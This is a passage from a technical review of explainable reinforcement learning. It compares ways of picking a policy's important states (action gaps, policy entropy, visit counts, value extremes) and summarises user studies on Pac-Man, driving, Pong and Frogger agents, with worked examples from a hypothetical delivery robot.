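Here V is the sum of both agents' rescaled state values. The paper explains the choice with an example in which one driving agent would overtake on the left and another on the right. Each may rate the other's move as poor, yet both can end up in the same place a few seconds later. A gap computed at the moment of disagreement would make the choice of side look important, while the difference between the end states would be close to zero.

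Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, rank complete runs of a single agent. They object that best-minus-worst can be large in a state with several good actions, which is the stairwell case again. Their answer keeps best-minus-worst, multiplies it by a second factor and averages the product over the run:

I(τ) = (1/T) Σ [max Q(sₜ, a) − min Q(sₜ, a)] × R(sₜ, aₜ)

T is the number of steps. They tried five versions of R and preferred |V(s)/V(final state)|, which is meant to capture closeness to the goal. The test data came from all of training, so it included both good and bad runs. In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, the five top-ranked runs under the plain gap averaged a reward of 117 and all ran to the 1,000-step time limit. With the goal factor, the top five averaged 207 and took 319 steps. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, the difference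 was tiny, at 68.8 steps against 70.

The factor helps find successful runs, at least in LunarLander, but the log already contains each run's total reward, and sorting by that would find them more directly. The method also depends on the level of the state values, so adding a constant to every reward can change its results. In Acrobot, the agent loses a point per step until it succeeds, so state values are most negative far from the goal. The printed formula takes absolute values, so it oddly gives those distant states the largest factor.

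Averaging can also hide a serious decision in a long run. With the plain gap, a 20-step delivery with 19 corridor steps and one bridge step scores 1.93, while a four-step delivery with three corridor steps and one fork step scores 2.0. The longer trip ranks lower despite containing the far more serious decision, because the corridor steps lower its average. Clifford and colleagues also found that the runs of a fully trained agent are nearly identical in quality, so ranking them explains little. They propose going back to a few critical states within one good run, which is roughly the original HIGHLIGHTS approach.

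Trajectories can also explain how a policy was learned. *TREX* (2026) contrasts HIGHLIGHTS with a method that repeatedly trains small policies with some trajectories left out of the data and attributes any change in behaviour to the omitted ones. The trajectories it identifies as the source of a decision may look unremarkable on video.

### Do people learn more from these highlights?

Huber and colleagues recruited 134 people on Mechanical Turk and gave each of them one of four kinds of summary. Each summary had five clips, either random or chosen by the second-best gap with a filter against similar states. Two of the four kinds also had saliency maps, which are green overlays marking the parts of the screen that contributed most to the agent's decision. Of the three Pac-Man agents, one had the normal game rewards, one earned reward only for power pills, and one received an extra penalty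 when a ghost caught it.

In one task, people saw the agents in pairs and chose which should play on their behalf. Without saliency maps, those who saw highlights got 2.1 of the three pairs right on average, against 1.63 for those who saw random clips (p = 0.014). Guessing would give 1.5, so people learned almost nothing from the random clips about which agent was better. With saliency maps, people chose correctly 71% of the time with highlights and 65% with random clips, and the difference wasn't significant.

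In the other task, participants identified the objects that mattered most to an agent's strategy, gaining points for right answers and losing points for wrong ones. Highlights raised the average score from 1.5 to 2.5 without the maps and from 0.73 to 2.55 with them, and both differences were significant. The maps produced no significant improvement on any measure. They may have helped people describe strategies in their own words (p = 0.088), but most participants never mentioned the maps.

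This is good evidence for the second-best gap and the similarity filter used together, but it doesn't separate their effects. The study also didn't test whether the second-best gap beats best-minus-worst, which the researchers had dropped before the study began.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) replaced the saliency maps with bar charts. Its agents learned a separate action value for each kind of reward, so a chart could show how much of an action's value came from, for example, speeding up and how much from changing lanes. Participants had to identify which of two rewards an agent prioritized. After screening, 127 people judged driving agents on a simulated motorway and 159 judged Pac-Man agents. The study selected motorway highlights by the gap between the best and worst action values,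 and Pac-Man highlights by the gap between the best and second-best.

The charts helped in both environments. Highlights without charts beat random clips in Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but made no significant difference on the motorway. The second-best gap may not explain this contrast, because the two studies also differed in the game, the agents, the number of clips and the use of a similarity filter. Septon and colleagues guess that the motorway doesn't allow very different behaviour.

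Adding highlights to the charts brought no overall gain, though it may have helped when an agent's preferences were close together. For a driving agent that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people with charts were right 55% of the time with highlighted states and 44% with random ones, but the confidence intervals overlap. The charts came with still images instead of video, so people who got them couldn't see what happened before and after each decision. They still did better than people who watched video, which suggests that charts help people identify an agent's preferences more than well-chosen footage does.

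Highlights chosen by the second-best gap did badly in a test by Amitai and Amir, in which 74 people compared agents playing Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river. All three agents were reasonably competent, though the best scored about twice as much as the others. People who saw separate highlights of each agent struggled to pick the better one, while those who saw the agents' disagreements side by side did significantly better in all three pairings. Participants' comments suggest that much of the difficulty came from a single clip in which the best agent's frog hopped back and forth between logs, which viewers took for indecision.

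Admoni and colleagues' 2025 comparison of highlight videos with written summaries measured a state's importance as the value of the best action minus that of the worst. It used a small grid world where the agent must find a key and unlock a door. One agent had a wide field of view, one could see only a 3-by-3 area, and one moved at random. The highlight videos contained 20 clips drawn from 300 runs. The language model, GPT-4 Turbo, received a step-by-step written log of 50 complete runs. In the matching task, participants chose from three 20-second clips, and they did about equally well with text and video (p between 0.31 and 0.41 on the three questions), but the text made them more confident about the agent with the 3-by-3 view.

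People strongly preferred the text but did no better with it, so some of its appeal was probably having the interpretation done for them. A summary can also sound confident and be wrong. The paper's sample summary describes behaviour "across 70 episodes", but the log held only 50 episodes, and 70 was the maximum number of steps in a run.

The agents in that study were trained with PPO, a method that produces action probabilities and an estimate of state value but no action values. The paper gives the best-minus-worst formula for its highlights without explaining where the action values came from. Clifford and colleagues, who also used PPO, built a table of action values from the trained agent's value estimates. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) also had no action values and scored states by the policy's action probabilities instead.

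## Policy entropy and critical states

Where an agent has no action values, a score can use its action probabilities instead. Huang and colleagues proposed the entropy of the policy in a state:

H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

With natural logarithms, entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action in s, 0.69 if it splits evenly between two actions, and 1.39 if it picks evenly among four. A state is critical when its entropy is below a threshold t:

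critical states = {s : H(s) < t}

The reasoning is that a policy should concentrate probability on a few actions where the others would do damage, and spread it out where the choice makes little difference. On an empty highway, a driver can make small changes in speed or position, but when a car just ahead brakes hard, the driver has to brake too. The reasoning only works if something in training makes the policy spread probability out.

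### Rewarding randomness

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises only the return, and the policy with the highest return takes the best action every time, even in the delivery robot's corridor. Its entropy is 0 in the corridor, beside the stairwell, on the bridge and at the fork, so any positive threshold makes all four states critical.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for acting at random. The agent maximises

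E[Σ γᵗ (rₜ + αH(sₜ))]

where α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. With α = 1, picking evenly among four actions earns a bonus of 1.39. In the corridor this costs 0.25 in expected return, the gap between the best and the average action, so it pays. On the bridge it would cost 21.75. Beside the stairwell, picking among all four actions would cost about 12, but picking among the three safe ones costs 0.1 and still earns a bonus of 1.10.

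Huang and colleagues trained their driving agents with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a maximum-entropy method that learns a policy and action values in parallel, and found that the resulting critical states made sense. *Crafting Desirable Climate Trajectories with RL Explored Socio-Environmental Simulations* (2024) adds an entropy term to PPO for the same reason. Without one, a policy can become nearly certain of its actions too early, and almost every state then looks critical. The paper also replaces the threshold with a continuous score, the difference between the network's raw outputs (logits) for different actions, and plots it over 1,000 trajectories.

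### Temperature and action gaps

The bonus ties entropy to action values. In a single state, the best policy under the new objective maximises

Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) + αH(s)

with the probabilities summing to 1. Q now includes the entropy bonuses that the agent will collect later. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives

Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s) − α − λ = 0

where λ is the multiplier for the constraint. Solving for the probability gives

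π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/α)

with the sum running over all actions b. The usual name for α is the temperature. For any two actions, the difference between their log-probabilities is the difference between their values divided by α. A logit difference is therefore an action gap in other units, provided the policy has this form. A PPO policy need not.

Here are the delivery robot's entropies, with the action values held fixed:

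| State | Entropy at temperature 1 | Entropy at temperature 20 |
|---|---|---|
| C: narrow bridge | 0.00 | 1.13 |
| D: fork between two routes | 0.04 | 1.38 |
| B: beside a stairwell | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| A: open corridor | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| E: jammed lift | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The order of the fork and the stairwell in the entropy ranking depends on the temperature. At temperature 1, the stairwell has the entropy of an even choice among three actions. The fourth action has a probability of less than one in a billion billion, and the entropy would be practically the same if that action were worse by 10 instead of 48. At temperature 20, the difference of 6 at the fork hardly affects the policy, but the difference of 48 at the stairwell still does.

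The ranking keeps changing outside this range. At temperature 0.01, it is the same as the ranking by the gap between the best and second-best actions, with the stairwell behind the corridor. At temperature 30, the stairwell overtakes even the bridge, at 1.26 against 1.28. When the temperature is high compared with the differences in value, entropy is approximately

H(s) ≈ log |A| − Var[Q(s, a)] / (2α²)

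so the ranking approaches the one by variance. Entropy is thus a family of scores that runs from the second-best gap to the variance, and a setting chosen for training decides which member the viewer gets.

High temperatures make entropy sensitive to disasters, but they also lead the robot to cause some disasters itself. At temperature 20, the robot would step off the bridge in 41% of visits and take the stairs in 3%.

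An entropy threshold depends on the temperature and, like a gap threshold, on the scale of rewards. A threshold of 0.5 selects the bridge and the fork at temperature 1 and nothing at temperature 20. Multiplying every reward by 20 has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature by 20.

Entropy is robust to badly chosen action sets. At temperature 1, adding the parcel-throwing action changes none of the entropies in the table. Adding a second safe command on the bridge raises the bridge's entropy from 0 to 0.69, so it ranks behind the fork but still ahead of the stairwell. Duplicating every command would raise every entropy by 0.69 and leave the ranking unchanged.

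### What low entropy can hide

Low entropy shows that a policy favours some action, but not why. The alternatives may be dangerous, or the policy may have wrongly learned that they are. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) describes a training method that tries alternative actions in high-entropy states, and notes that this can miss low-entropy states where the policy is "confidently wrong". The method uses entropy only to propose states, then uses the outcomes of the trials to determine which were worth trying. A highlight summary that selects low-entropy states would include the confident errors, but it has no such second step, so viewers would have to distinguish the errors from skill themselves.

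Low entropy can also come from habit. Suppose the robot takes the same action in the corridor 99% of the time because early training happened to favour it. If it splits the remaining 1% evenly, its entropy there is 0.07, which ranks the corridor just behind the fork, even though the worst action in the corridor is worth at most 0.5 less than the best. Measuring the action gap would show that the habit is harmless, if the values were accurate. If the whole policy has collapsed, entropy is near zero everywhere and the ranking depends on tiny differences that may mean nothing.

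### Clipped actions

Huang and colleagues found action values a more reliable basis than entropy for identifying critical states, even though their car had continuous steering. In theory, entropy suits continuous actions better than a gap between action values does, because the range doesn't have to be divided into steps first. The researchers explain that a policy may learn to raise its entropy by exploiting features of the environment, such as action clipping.

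A policy can earn a large bonus for randomness while doing almost the same thing every time. The paper doesn't explain how, but the mechanism is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a steering command must lie between −1 and 1, and the simulator clips anything outside that range to the nearest limit. If a policy draws its commands from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, about 98% of the draws exceed 1, so the car nearly always steers as hard as it can to one side. But the entropy of that distribution is log 2 + 1.42 = 2.11, well above the 0.69 of a uniform distribution over the permitted range, so the entropy rule treats the state as unimportant.

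He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, studied this kind of mismatch in PPO agents controlling a simulated leg with 80 muscles. With clipping, 89% of the muscle commands fell within 5% of a limit. Removing the randomness reduced this only to 84%, so randomness alone did not explain it. In 82% of cases, the mean of the bell curve lay outside the permitted range.

They then replaced clipping with a smooth function that squeezes any number into the range, and trained three versions. The share of commands near a limit was 71% with a bonus for entropy measured before squeezing, 30% with no bonus, and 19% with a bonus for entropy measured after squeezing. The bonus measured after squeezing pulls the mean of the bell curve back into range, but the one measured before only widens the curve, because a bell curve's entropy depends on its width and not on its mean.

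The critical-state rule fails for these agents because the width of their bell curve is a learned number that does not depend on the state. Entropy before squeezing is therefore identical in every state, so a threshold makes either all of them critical or none. Entropy after squeezing does vary, but partly because squeezing compresses commands near a limit, which gives an extreme command low entropy whether or not anything is at stake. He and colleagues were not studying highlights. The driving agents of Huang and colleagues used a different method and a mixture of four bell curves, so it is unknown how much this problem affects them. Anyone scoring a continuous-control agent by entropy should at least check whether the width varies with the state.

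### When high entropy marks the critical states

*CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the rule and treats *high* entropy as the sign of a critical state. Its agents are language models that answer questions by searching the web over several steps. It defines a state's criticality as the standard deviation of the final reward when the agent redraws its action in that state and then always takes its most likely action.

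They measured this in 294 states from 70 tasks. In more than half, redrawing the action made almost no difference to the result. In about 10%, the standard deviation exceeded 0.4. The more critical states had higher entropy (p = 0.002). The effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.42, means that if one picks a high-criticality and a low-criticality state at random, the first has the higher entropy about 71% of the time, ignoring ties. (The entropy is itself an estimate. An action here is a whole passage of text, so Shen and colleagues average over sampled passages and correct for length.)

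Much of the contradiction comes from the difference in definitions. Huang and colleagues ask what would happen if the agent acted at random, while Shen and colleagues ask what happens when it samples another action from its own policy. Like Spielberg and Azaria's weighted variance, Shen and colleagues' measure is zero for an agent that always takes the same action. For the delivery robot at temperature 1, the standard deviation of the action values under its own policy is 0.48 at the fork, 0.18 in the corridor, 0.08 beside the stairwell and 0 on the bridge. The bridge therefore ranks joint last by this measure, although it ranks first under Huang and colleagues' definition.

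High entropy can also have different causes. A fully trained maximum-entropy agent spreads its choices where the actions are about equally good. A language model may spread them because it can't tell which search will work, even though one of them would. Entropy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so whether to select low- or high-entropy states has to depend on how the agent was trained and what the summary is for. Low entropy suits a viewer who wants to see where the agent has learned to strongly prefer particular actions. High entropy is probably better for a developer looking for decisions that further training could improve.

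Papers also sometimes misstate whether critical states have high or low entropy. Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, list "finding states with high-entropy action distributions" among existing ways to summarise a policy. If they mean critical states, this is backwards, because critical states have low entropy. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* defines a state's importance as negative entropy but prints the formula for ordinary entropy. Code that followed the printed formula would favour the least critical states.

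### False positives and false negatives

Huang and colleagues intended critical states to help people decide whether to use a robot and when to take over from it. They compare the robot's critical states with those a human expert would name. A false positive is a state that is critical for the robot but not for the human, as when a car treats slowing down as essential despite having plenty of room ahead. A false negative is critical only for the human, such as a red light that the car doesn't treat as special. Either one suggests that the robot hasn't learned the task correctly. A third kind of error occurs when a state is critical for both but the robot takes the wrong action.

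They therefore advise a person supervising the robot to take over only in states that the person considers critical but the robot does not. If the person doesn't consider a state critical, there is no need to step in. If both consider it critical, the person has already seen the robot act correctly and can leave it alone.

The entropy rule can produce both kinds of mismatch even when the robot has misunderstood nothing. At temperature 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the delivery robot's critical states are the bridge and the fork, but a building manager would more likely name the bridge and the stairwell. The fork then looks like a false positive and the stairwell a false negative, so the manager should take over beside the stairs, where the robot is practically certain not to fall. Using the gap in value between the best and average actions, with a threshold of 10, selects exactly the manager's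 two states. Huang and colleagues suspect that a robot which performs well but has senseless critical states shouldn't be trusted in new situations. That may be right for critical states based on values, but the entropy rule itself may be the source of a senseless set.

False negatives are hard to spot. A viewer who sees ten critical states, none with a red light, has to work out whether the robot doesn't treat red lights as critical or the ten examples just left them out. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method puts this burden on the user.

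### The Pong and driving studies

The first of their two studies tested how people react to each kind of error. It used Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and divided 72 participants among six conditions. Five groups each saw a set of critical states that either was correct or contained a false negative, a weak false positive, a clear false positive or a wrong action. The sixth group learned only that the policy wins 95% of the time. Everyone then looked at six game situations, two of them truly critical, and said whether they would take control.

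Compared with the correct set, wrong actions lowered people's trust and made them less willing to use the robot and more likely to think it needed help (p < 0.0001 for all three). People also took control more often in one of the critical situations (p = 0.05) and in one that was only weakly critical (p < 0.01). False positives and false negatives did not significantly lower people's ratings. They seemed to make people take control somewhat more often in the critical situations, but this was not significant either (p = 0.11). Even after seeing a correct set, almost half of the participants took control in a critical situation that the robot could handle.

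People noticed when a robot acted wrongly, but there is little sign that they noticed when it attended to the wrong things. With about 12 people per condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pong may also be so simple that people assume a robot can handle situations they haven't seen, as Huang and colleagues suggest.

The second study used real trained policies for a simulated car on a highway. The better policy trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once every 700 time steps, while the worse one trained for 3,000 and crashed once every 640. Despite the similar crash rates, the worse policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one handled, and at least two of its critical states were false positives. Sixty participants saw both policies, presented as ten critical states per policy, a one-minute drive or random states.

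People who saw critical states tended to rate the better policy higher on all five questions, but the difference was significant only for the question asking whether they agreed with the car about which states were critical (p = 0.01). For the question on trust, there was weak evidence that the type of summary affected how well people told the policies apart (p = 0.1).

The clearer result came from asking people how likely they were to take control in seven critical traffic situations. Those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001), and neither comparison group showed this difference. The group that had seen critical states was also less inclined than the others to take over from either policy. The test pooled all seven situations, so it doesn't show that people would take over in the specific situations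 the worse policy couldn't handle.

Neither study tested the entropy rule. The researchers assembled the Pong sets by hand and chose the driving states by action values, after dividing the steering range into 200 steps. Saulières describes their critical states in terms of action values alone, which fits what the researchers showed people.

### Later tests with people

Some later systems combine the rule with other components. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) summarises a policy as a graph of grouped states. According to Saulières, the graph highlights important groups by applying the approach of Huang and colleagues to the agent's action probabilities. With the graph, people interpreted trained policies correctly 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the next best method. The graph also includes descriptions in words and the transitions between groups, so the result can't be credited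 to the highlighting. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, giving the entropy criterion more weight was associated with moderately more informative explanations, but the learner was a neural network used as a proxy for a person.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct test. The agent moved through a grid of four connected rooms. One group of participants saw ten runs containing the agent's lowest-entropy states, another saw ten random runs, and a third saw "counterfactual" runs, in which a separate exploration policy first led the agent to places it would not normally visit.

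In one task, people had to pick the agent's real behaviour from three videos, with the agent now starting in a different room, where it usually failed. People who had seen counterfactual runs were right 36% of the time, significantly more often than the others but barely above the 33% expected from guessing. The critical-state group scored 15% and the random group 4%, with ten people in each. Scores this far below chance suggest that the clips misled people, who had watched an agent that usually succeeded. One of the wrong videos showed an agent that always succeeded. In a second task, predicting whether the agent would reach its goal, the three groups scored between 63% and 69%, with no significant differences.

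This is weak evidence against the rule, because Frost and colleagues designed the experiment around a change for which they expected critical states to work badly. Neither the critical nor the random runs entered the room used in the first task, so no way of scoring the recorded states could have added it. The low-entropy condition also showed whole runs instead of short clips around the key states, so much of what people saw had nothing to do with entropy. The training method, A2C, is also not a maximum-entropy method, although programmers often add a small entropy bonus to it.

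*Explaining robot policies* (Watkins, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports a more favourable result for critical states. In environments with many possible states, people understand a robot's policy more quickly if they see the states where taking a particular action is important. When the robot will work in conditions unlike those of its training, states that it doesn't visit by itself are more useful.

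## Visit counts, certainty, value extremes and sequences

Action gaps and policy entropy both describe the choice an agent faces in a single state. People watching an agent may also want to know where it spends its time, what it has rarely encountered and what it is trying to reach. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* proposes scores for these, called interestingness elements, and tests several of them on people.

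Most of the elements need only counters that an agent can update as it plays. The number of visits to state s is n(s), the number of times the agent took action a there is n(s, a), and the number of times s′ came next is n(s, a, s′). The counters also give an estimate of how the environment behaves:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a)

The remaining elements use the agent's estimated action values, with the highest one in each state serving as the state value.

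### Three agents playing Frogger

Sequeira and Gervasio tested the elements on Frogger, where a player steers frogs one at a time across a busy road and then over a river on floating logs. The agent earns 5,000 points for each frog that reaches a lilypad on the far side, and loses 200 for each death and 1 for each step. A level is complete when two frogs are on lilypads, and the cars and logs then speed up. The player has three lives and loses one after using up the 100 moves allowed for a level.

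The agent's state consists only of what lies to the north, south, east and west of the frog, each of which can be nothing, water, a car, a log, a lilypad or the edge of the screen. Two quite different screens can therefore count as the same state. There are 1,296 possible states, of which the agents encountered between 194 and 390.

The "optimized" agent sees cars at a moderate distance, tuned for good play. The "high-vision" agent sees them from more than twice as far away. This makes it overcautious, probably because its state records that a car is present but not how far away. The "fear-water" agent sees as far as the optimized one, but it loses 10,000 points for dying in the river, twice what it earns for reaching a lilypad. It also started training with action values of 0 instead of 5,000. High starting values make untried actions look attractive, so this agent had less reason to try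 them.

Over 2,000 test games after training, they performed as follows:

| Agent | Mean level | Deaths in river | Deaths by car | Lives lost to move limit | Total lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 | 3,460 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 | 4,326 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 | 6,000 |

The fear-water agent lost all three lives in every game and never reached a lilypad. It could cross the road but would not jump onto a log.

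### Frequent and infrequent states

The frequency score is n(s), the number of visits to state s. In Frogger, a state counted as frequent if it had at least 15,000 visits and infrequent if it had at most 150. Each agent played 4,000 games of up to 300 steps, including training, so a frequent state made up at least 1.25% of the agent's steps. An infrequent state occurred at most once every 27 games or so, on average.

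Here are the visit counts and state values for the delivery robot, next to its ranking by the gap between the best and worst actions:

| State | Visits | State value | Rank by best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open corridor | 600 | 10 | 4 |
| B: beside a stairwell | 250 | 8 | 1 |
| C: narrow bridge | 40 | 9 | 2 |
| D: fork between two routes | 100 | 12 | 3 |
| E: jammed lift | 10 | −30 | 5 |

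The corridor is the most visited state and the jammed lift is the least visited. The fork has the highest state value, and the lift, which every gap measure ranks last, has the lowest. The stairwell and the bridge are extreme in neither of the new columns, so a summary built from the extremes of visits and value would omit both places where a wrong move does the most harm.

A state may have a low visit count because the environment seldom produces it, the agent avoids it, or it lies off the agent's usual route. In the high-vision agent's rarest states, the frog was on a log near the left edge of the river. These states were rare because the agent avoided the left side of the road, where it couldn't see cars entering the screen, and so usually reached the river on the right. A viewer who sees a clip of these states without this explanation may mistake it for typical play.

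### Counts from training and counts from afterwards

A visit count depends on when visits are counted, which Sequeira and Gervasio leave to the user. In their experiment, they counted over 2,000 training games and 2,000 test games but took clips only from the test games. They wanted the scores to reflect what the agent found difficult while learning, without showing people blunders it made only because it was still exploring.

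Visit counts from the two periods can differ. For example, the delivery robot might spend much of its training stuck in a loading bay and then learn never to go in. Combined counters could list the bay among its most common states, even though no clip from a test run could show it. Counters started after training would omit the bay, which suits a viewer who wants to know what the robot does now but not a developer who wants to know what it learned to avoid.

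Similarly, the fear-water agent had 35 infrequent states, compared with 8 for the optimized agent, and 16 states that it had not visited since the first 40% of its history, compared with 2. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute this partly to the agent quickly learning to avoid the logs. Its early attempts at the river would have explained its later behaviour well, but they happened in training, so they could not appear in the summary.

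### Why counting fails in large state spaces

Counting works in Frogger because the agents visit only a few hundred states. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) points out that in large domains an agent rarely visits the same state more than once. If nearly every state has a count of 1, no state is frequent and almost all of them tie for rarest.

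One could instead count visits to similar states, such as those within some distance of the current one. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) and *SUN* (2026) both describe how this becomes harder in high-dimensional spaces. The volume within a given radius is proportional to the radius raised to the number of dimensions, so in eight dimensions, halving the radius shrinks the volume by a factor of 256. With a small radius, almost every state again has a count of one. In the eight-dimensional version of the LunarLander game, only the largest radius tried in *SUN* was adequate. Dividing the space into cells has the same problem, since 50 intervals per dimension make about 39 trillion cells in eight dimensions.

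Bellemare and colleagues replace the count with a "pseudo-count". They start from a density model, a program that estimates how probable a state is, given those seen so far. Let ρ be the probability that the model gives a state, and ρ′ the probability it would give after seeing that state once more. If these came from N visits out of n, they would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving the two equations for N gives

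N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For the bridge, exact frequencies are ρ = 40/1,000 and ρ′ = 41/1,001, and the formula returns 40. A density model that recognises similar states also gives a sensible count to a state the agent has never seen in exactly that form. In Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a road, pseudo-counts were correctly higher for the start position than for a successful crossing, but they were only a fraction of the true counts, and the ratio between them was wrong. They are good enough for ranking states, but a cut-off of 150 would no longer correspond to 150 actual visits.

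*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* uses the Coin-Flipping Network, a method that takes less computation. Each time the agent visits a state, the method draws a new list of random +1s and −1s and trains a neural network to predict the list from the state. After n visits, the best prediction for each entry is the average of its n coin flips, and the expected square of that average is 1/n. This would be about 0.0017 for the corridor's 600 visits and 0.1 for the lift's ten.

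Researchers developed these estimates to make agents explore, and the estimates can do that well without matching what a person would find unusual. If a highlight system used them, the way the model measures similarity would determine which states count as rare. For example, a change in lighting might make a familiar corridor count as new.

### Certain and uncertain executions

Execution certainty measures how consistently the agent acts in a state. It uses the evenness index, which ecologists apply to the mix of species in a habitat:

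ξ(s) = −(1 / log |A|) Σ p(a) log p(a), with p(a) = n(s, a) / n(s)

Evenness is 0 if the agent has always taken the same action in s and 1 if it has taken every action equally often. In Frogger, states with an evenness of at most 0.1 counted as certain and those with at least 0.85 as uncertain.

The formula is policy entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but it uses the actions the agent has taken instead of the probabilities in its policy. It therefore works for an agent whose policy nobody can inspect. If the counts include training, however, evenness can be high even if the agent was never uncertain. An agent that always turned left for the first half of its visits to a state and always turned right for the second half has an evenness of 0.5 over four actions, although it was certain at every visit and only its preferred action changed.

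Small counts are also a problem. Suppose the delivery robot takes the safe action on 39 of its 40 visits to the bridge and a wrong one once. The evenness is 0.08, so the bridge counts as certain. If the robot takes that wrong action twice in the 40 visits, the evenness rises to 0.14 and the bridge no longer counts as certain. A state visited once always has an evenness of 0, so it counts as perfectly certain. With four actions, a state needs at least four visits to count as uncertain, because even three different actions in three visits give only 0.79. It would be sensible to require a minimum number of visits before scoring a state.

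In Frogger, more skilled agents had more certain states and fewer uncertain ones. The optimized agent had 33 certain states and 8 uncertain ones, the high-vision agent had 10 and 13, and the fear-water agent had 2 and 14. The optimized agent acted most consistently on the river, where it had to jump between logs, and least consistently when cars trapped it near the edge of the road. The fear-water agent acted consistently only when avoiding cars.

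### Certain and uncertain transitions

An agent can always take the same action and still not know what will follow. The appendix to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* measures this by applying the evenness index to the next states, P̂(s′ | s, a), for each state and action. A value near 0 means that one outcome nearly always follows, and a value near 1 means that several outcomes are about equally common. (The index must divide by the logarithm of the number of next states actually seen. If it used all the states in the game, two equally likely outcomes would score close to zero, and hardly anything could reach the paper's threshold of 0.9.)

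The high-vision agent had 20 uncertain transitions, compared with 9 for the optimized agent and 5 for the fear-water agent. They occurred when it moved north into a lane that looked empty, near the left edge of the road. Most cars enter from that side, and the agent can't see them until they are on the screen. Moves in Frogger are deterministic, so much of the uncertainty comes from what this agent can't see rather than from chance in the game. The score doesn't distinguish between these two sources, although a developer could fix only the first, by giving the agent better sensors.

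A single clip can show only one outcome of an uncertain transition, so viewers would need several clips of the same state and action to see that the result varies. The user study left out transition certainty, so there is no evidence on whether people would find it useful.

### Minima and maxima of state value

A state is a local minimum if its value is no higher than that of any state observed to follow it, and a local maximum if its value is no lower:

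minimum: V(s) ≤ V(s′) for every observed next state s′

maximum: V(s) ≥ V(s′) for every observed next state s′

Sequeira and Gervasio interpret maxima as the agent's goals and minima as situations it wants to avoid. For maxima, the reason is easy to see from a step with a predictable result, where V(s) = r + γV(s′). Rearranging gives

V(s) − V(s′) = r − (1 − γ)V(s′)

If a step brings no reward and the values are positive, value rises as the agent approaches a reward. Value falls only when r is greater than (1 − γ)V(s′). With a discount factor of 0.99 and a next state with a value of 100, that threshold is 1. A maximum therefore tends to come just before a substantial reward. In Frogger, the optimized agent's maxima occurred when the frog was on a log facing the lilypads.

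The same equation shows why a minimum in value need not be a bad situation. Value is lowest right after a reward, because the next reward is then furthest away. The optimized agent's minima included the moment when a new frog appears at the bottom of the screen, whether the previous one had died or reached a lilypad. A viewer who is shown such a clip as a situation to avoid will find no danger in it.

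Maxima can also show, without a human viewer, that an agent has learned the wrong goal. The designer lists the states that should be goals and checks whether the agent's maxima are among them. The optimized and high-vision agents faced a lilypad in all their maxima, but the fear-water agent did not face one in any of its three. Its highest-valued state had water to the north, a car to the south and the edge of the screen to the west, and in its lowest-valued state it was surrounded by cars.

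The definition depends on what the agent has tried. If the log contains only one next state for s, then s is automatically a local minimum or maximum, because its value must be either no higher or no lower than that of the next state. When a fixed policy runs in a predictable environment, this is true of every state, and each step on the way to a distant goal counts as a local minimum. The test is informative only when the log contains other actions or varying outcomes, which is a good reason to include training data.

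These extremes are local, which also makes them different from the highest and lowest values in a table. Suppose the delivery robot's log shows it going from the stairwell, worth 8, to either the corridor, worth 10, or the bridge, worth 9. The stairwell is then a local minimum, but only because its neighbours are slightly better.

### From a minimum to a maximum

Isolated moments don't show how an agent gets from one to another. The sequence element looks for the likeliest path from a local minimum to a local maximum, so that viewers can watch the agent get out of a poor situation and reach a goal. The probability of moving from one state to the next under the agent's behaviour is

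p(s′ | s) = Σ [n(s, a) / n(s)] P̂(s′ | s, a)

summed over the actions. The probability of a whole path is then the product of its steps:

p(s₁ | s₀) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₖ | sₖ₋₁)

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* prints a sum in place of this product, but the intended formula must be a product. A path of two steps with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.4. The sum is 1.3, which can't be a probability. Four steps of 0.6 each have a product of 0.13 and a sum of 2.4, so choosing the largest sum would favour the longer and less likely path, and repeating a loop would increase the sum without limit. The error may come from the method of calculation. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, which the paper cites, adds up the lengths of the steps. If the length of a step is −log p, the shortest path has the largest product.

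Multiplying the probabilities of the steps assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. In Frogger this is only roughly true, because a log or car that has just gone out of view still affects what happens next. A path built from separate steps may therefore look more likely than it is, or may never have occurred in full in any game.

Even the most likely path can be improbable. A path of ten steps, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of 0.35, so about two runs in three would depart from it. The element found 28 reasonably certain sequences for the optimized agent, 8 for the high-vision agent and 6 for the fear-water agent.

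### The Frogger study

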